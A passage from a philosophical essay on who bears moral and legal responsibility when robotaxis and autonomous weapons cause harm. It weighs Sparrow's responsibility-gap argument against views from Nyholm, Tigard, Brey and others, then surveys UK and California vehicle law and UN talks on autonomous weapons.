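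The Gradient accepts the engineering approach for today's weapons but not for Sparrow's aircraft. Even if better training led soldiers to commit fewer war crimes, we would still blame a well-trained soldier who shot a prisoner. A low rate of wrongdoing does not excuse someone who chose to do wrong, and the same would be true of a machine that could choose in this sense.

### Acting together with a machine

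Sven Nyholm's 2018 article on human-robot collaborations disputes the first two steps of Sparrow's argument. He accepts that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have a kind of agency, but denies that they exercise it alone. People set a machine's goals, supervise it, and can stop it or change how it works. People and machines therefore act together under human direction, and the people in charge are responsible for these joint actions. Similarly, a head chef who tells a trainee to prepare the fish is responsible for the meal even though she didn't cook it.

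On this view, a machine can have some agency without creating a responsibility gap, because it makes its choices within an activity that someone else manages. This view fits robotaxis well. Waymo decides where its cars operate, monitors their performance and updates them, so it is clearly the senior partner. The passenger only picks a destination, and so is more like the chef's customer.

Nyholm's account is harder to apply when supervision stops. Nobody can call back a drone whose radio link has failed in its final dive, so the direction has to come earlier, from whoever chose the target and launched the drone knowing the link could fail. The account is also less helpful for deciding which human is responsible. In the Uber case, the safety driver, the engineers who could change the car's software and the managers who decided how many people to put in the car were all directing it in some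 way.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021) that our ordinary practices of responsibility are flexible enough to deal with such technology. In a companion article, he suggests that some forms of responsibility could apply even to machines. He draws on three forms of responsibility that the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses her character. She is *answerable* for it if she can give her reasons for it. She is *accountable* for it if others can appropriately confront or penalise her for it.

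A robotaxi has features that partly resemble each kind of responsibility, but it is not answerable in Shoemaker's sense. It consistently leaves cyclists plenty of room, its logs can help explain a manoeuvre, and engineers can correct it after a crash. To be answerable, it would also have to treat something as a reason and be able to reconsider whether that reason was a good one. Helping to explain a crash is not enough, since an aircraft's flight recorder does that too and nobody considers it answerable. Tigard's proposal gives regulators a sensible list of features to require, but it would close a gap only where the people who build and run the machine were already answerable.

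### Robots that could be punished

The Gradient disputes the last step of Sparrow's reasoning. It argues that future military robots could deserve blame even if they couldn't feel pain, and that people would then have reason to punish them.

A robot fighting among people would meet situations that no fixed set of rules covers, so it would have to learn from its mistakes. Criticism is one of the main ways people learn from theirs, so the essay proposes giving the robot "machine guilt", a state that represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes it to revise how it judges its options. When officers blamed the robot for bombing the surrendering soldiers, it would register the wrong, revise how it judges its options, and tell the officers that it was changing.

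The essay says that such a robot would deserve blame because blaming it would serve the usual functions of blame, such as marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Disabling or destroying the robot could also express condemnation and reassure the public. The essay concedes that this would not strictly be punishment, which has to harm the one who receives it. But it argues that if we harm human offenders only because the pain of guilt helps them improve, a robot that could improve without pain would be better, and that if we just want offenders to hurt, we are at fault.

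This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks that suffering is the whole point of punishment. The argument is weaker on machine guilt, because software can easily come close to meeting the definition. NVIDIA's training formula gives a driving model a numerical penalty for a collision, and the model's parameters change as a result. Hardly anyone would call this guilt. One could reply that the penalty represents a collision, not a *wrong*. But then the robot needs the concept of a wrong, and the hard part is giving it that concept, not adding a mechanism for correcting errors.

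The robots in the essay would also have moral abilities only in warfare, "without full moral agency". A robot trained to tell combatants from civilians would not learn to tell students from professors. But understanding an unfamiliar surrender can depend on knowing things about people that have nothing to do with war, such as why someone might take off his boots. It is also unclear why anyone would need to punish these robots, since the essay concedes that engineers could build them to change as soon as someone told them they had done wrong.

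This does not apply to current weapons, which the essay expressly excludes, along with those we are likely to have in the near future. If an army destroyed a Kargu-2 today for killing a civilian, it would not be punishing the drone, and it would be destroying evidence.

### Brey's moral factors

Brey distinguishes individual ethics, the evaluation of people's choices, from what he calls structural ethics, the study of whole networks of people and things and how to rearrange them. He calls the parts of a network that influence a moral outcome or someone's behavior "moral factors." They can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. For example, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, while a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one.

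The table applies his distinctions to the Uber crash.

| Factor | What it influenced | How Brey could classify it | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that kept reclassifying Herzberg | The outcome | Negative and accidental | The engineers, and the managers who approved it for the road |
| Disabled emergency braking | The outcome | Negative and accidental: Uber meant to disable it but not to cause harm | Whoever at Uber made that decision |
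| The phone | The safety driver's behaviour | Negative and accidental | Vasquez |
| A crew of one | The safety driver's behaviour, since nobody was there to notice | Negative and accidental | The managers who removed the second person |

The last column contains only people because Brey holds that artefacts can be major causes of harm but cannot bear responsibility. He argues that calling both people and artefacts moral agents would hide a practical difference between them. We can change how a speed bump works only by rebuilding or removing it, whereas we can also persuade people with arguments.

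The approach corrects the tendency to blame only the nearest human. An investigator who had to list every factor would go on to find the missing crew member and the disabled brakes even after finding the phone. But the list doesn't show how much blame each person deserves. Brey suggests that dividing responsibility helps when many people have contributed, but we also need to know what each of them knew and could have done, which is a question for individual ethics.

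### Asking how to treat machines instead of what they are

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Behdadi and Munthe would rather ask how to treat machines than whether machines are moral agents, because they think people in the debate often use different concepts and so disagree less than they suppose. In their view, how far we include a machine in our moral practices should depend on the value of its work and the dangers of relying on it. They mention Nyholm's idea of shared agency as a step in this direction.

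Behdadi and Munthe's approach is good at exposing false solutions. Some philosophers have proposed closing responsibility gaps by having a person agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if the machine were a blameworthy agent, nobody else's promise could remove its guilt, just as a mother cannot make her adult son innocent by offering to go to prison for him. This problem doesn't arise if the machine isn't a moral agent. A commander who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon then takes on a duty to take care over how it is used, and we can blame her if she neglects that duty.

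They also discuss holding machines responsible whenever doing so would benefit society, and ask whether we would then have to hold infants responsible on the same grounds. This seems to me a serious problem for the proposal to leave moral agency out of the discussion. Even if blaming infants were useful, the natural reason not to blame them is that they cannot understand what they have done. But that is a fact about what infants are, which is the kind of fact the proposal was supposed to let us set aside.

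Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a related difficulty, the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of our moral practices may also exclude some people who belong in them, and loosening it to include all those people may let in some machines. A test of verbal reasoning, for instance, might exclude a man with a severe intellectual disability and admit a chatbot. We can avoid some of this difficulty because people may belong in our moral practices for reasons other than passing such a test. The man can be wronged and has a claim to respect whether or not he can be blamed, and a robotaxi has no such claim merely because it drives well.

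### How the law assigns responsibility

The law can make someone pay for a harm without finding anyone morally at fault, and it can even allow a claim against an object. Under maritime law, a creditor can sue a ship and have a court seize and sell it, though nobody thinks the ship has done wrong. If a legislature made robotaxis liable for damage, with an insurance fund attached to each car, that would not make them moral agents either.

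Present rules put responsibility on companies and people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who must respond when the car signals that she should take control. Prosecutors cannot charge her for how the car drives itself, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to mislead the regulator about safety. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 Act, an insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

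These rules should prevent some people from becoming crumple zones, but they protect only users of vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. They would not cover a safety driver testing a prototype, as Vasquez was.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn, but could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver. Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which can correct how its cars drive. The notice describes what the car did, and the company must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend permits.

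The law is less settled for weapons. A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war, whatever weapons they use. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because it generally requires proof that the person intended the crime or knew what would happen. A commander who expected a munition to hit a tank may not meet that condition if it hits a bus instead. This can leave a gap in criminal liability even when she was careless enough to deserve moral blame.

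States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) notes that these debates often return to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. He doubted the warning because a real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, not a handful, and because the warning system was new. Petrov could explain his decision, and his superiors could have held him to account if he had been wrong.

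In 2019 the states in these talks endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is not binding, and there is still no treaty. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to urge the negotiators to finish the elements of an agreement. The United States and Russia were among the five against. The negotiators' mandate runs until a review conference in November 2026, where any agreement will need consensus.
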